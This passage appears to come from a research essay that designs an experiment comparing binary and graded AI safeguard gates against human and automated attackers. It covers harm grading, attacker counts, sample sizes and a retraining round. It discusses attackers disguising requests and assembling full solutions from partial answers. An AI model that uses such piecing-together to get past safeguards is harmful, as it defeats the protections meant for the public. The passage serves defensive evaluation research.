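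To measure harm, graders should judge everything an attacker obtained as a whole, without knowing which gate the attacker faced. Judging answers one by one would miss an attacker who built a full solution from parts. The graders should also subtract whatever the attacker could have done with public tools. The researchers would record how many attempts each attacker made, how long the disguise took and who gave up, since a gate that makes most people quit can be useful even if experts still get through.

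Suppose 400 attackers face each gate and both gates burden harmless users equally. The binary gate gives full help to 40 attackers, while the graded gate gives full help to 10 and partial help to another 100. The graded gate does less harm only if a partial answer does less than 30 percent of the damage of a full one. A report that counted only full successes would make the graded gate look four times as safe, however harmful the partial answers were.

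The test would need many attackers. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the success rate from 10 to 5 percent takes about 430 attackers for each gate, and detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 4,700. Hiring that many skilled people would be very expensive, so a study of strong safeguards would probably need automated attackers for most of the attempts and human experts for a smaller check.

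A second round could test commitment. The researchers would retrain one copy of each gate on the requests it received, leave another copy unchanged, and bring in new attackers. If the theory is right, the retrained graded gate should look better than the unchanged copy on the old requests but do worse against the new attackers.

Researchers could also add the missing group to an existing design at much lower expense. In the Kenya experiment, some participants could receive a fixed prize if their predicted income passed a cutoff, with total payments the same as under the sloped rule. This would show directly whether people change their behavior less under a slope than under a cutoff. Hazimeh and colleagues' detector could give partial answers in a middle range of scores, with the attacker seeing only the answers. That would test how well the graded gate resists attack, but measuring how much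 a partial answer helps an honest user would still require people with work to do.
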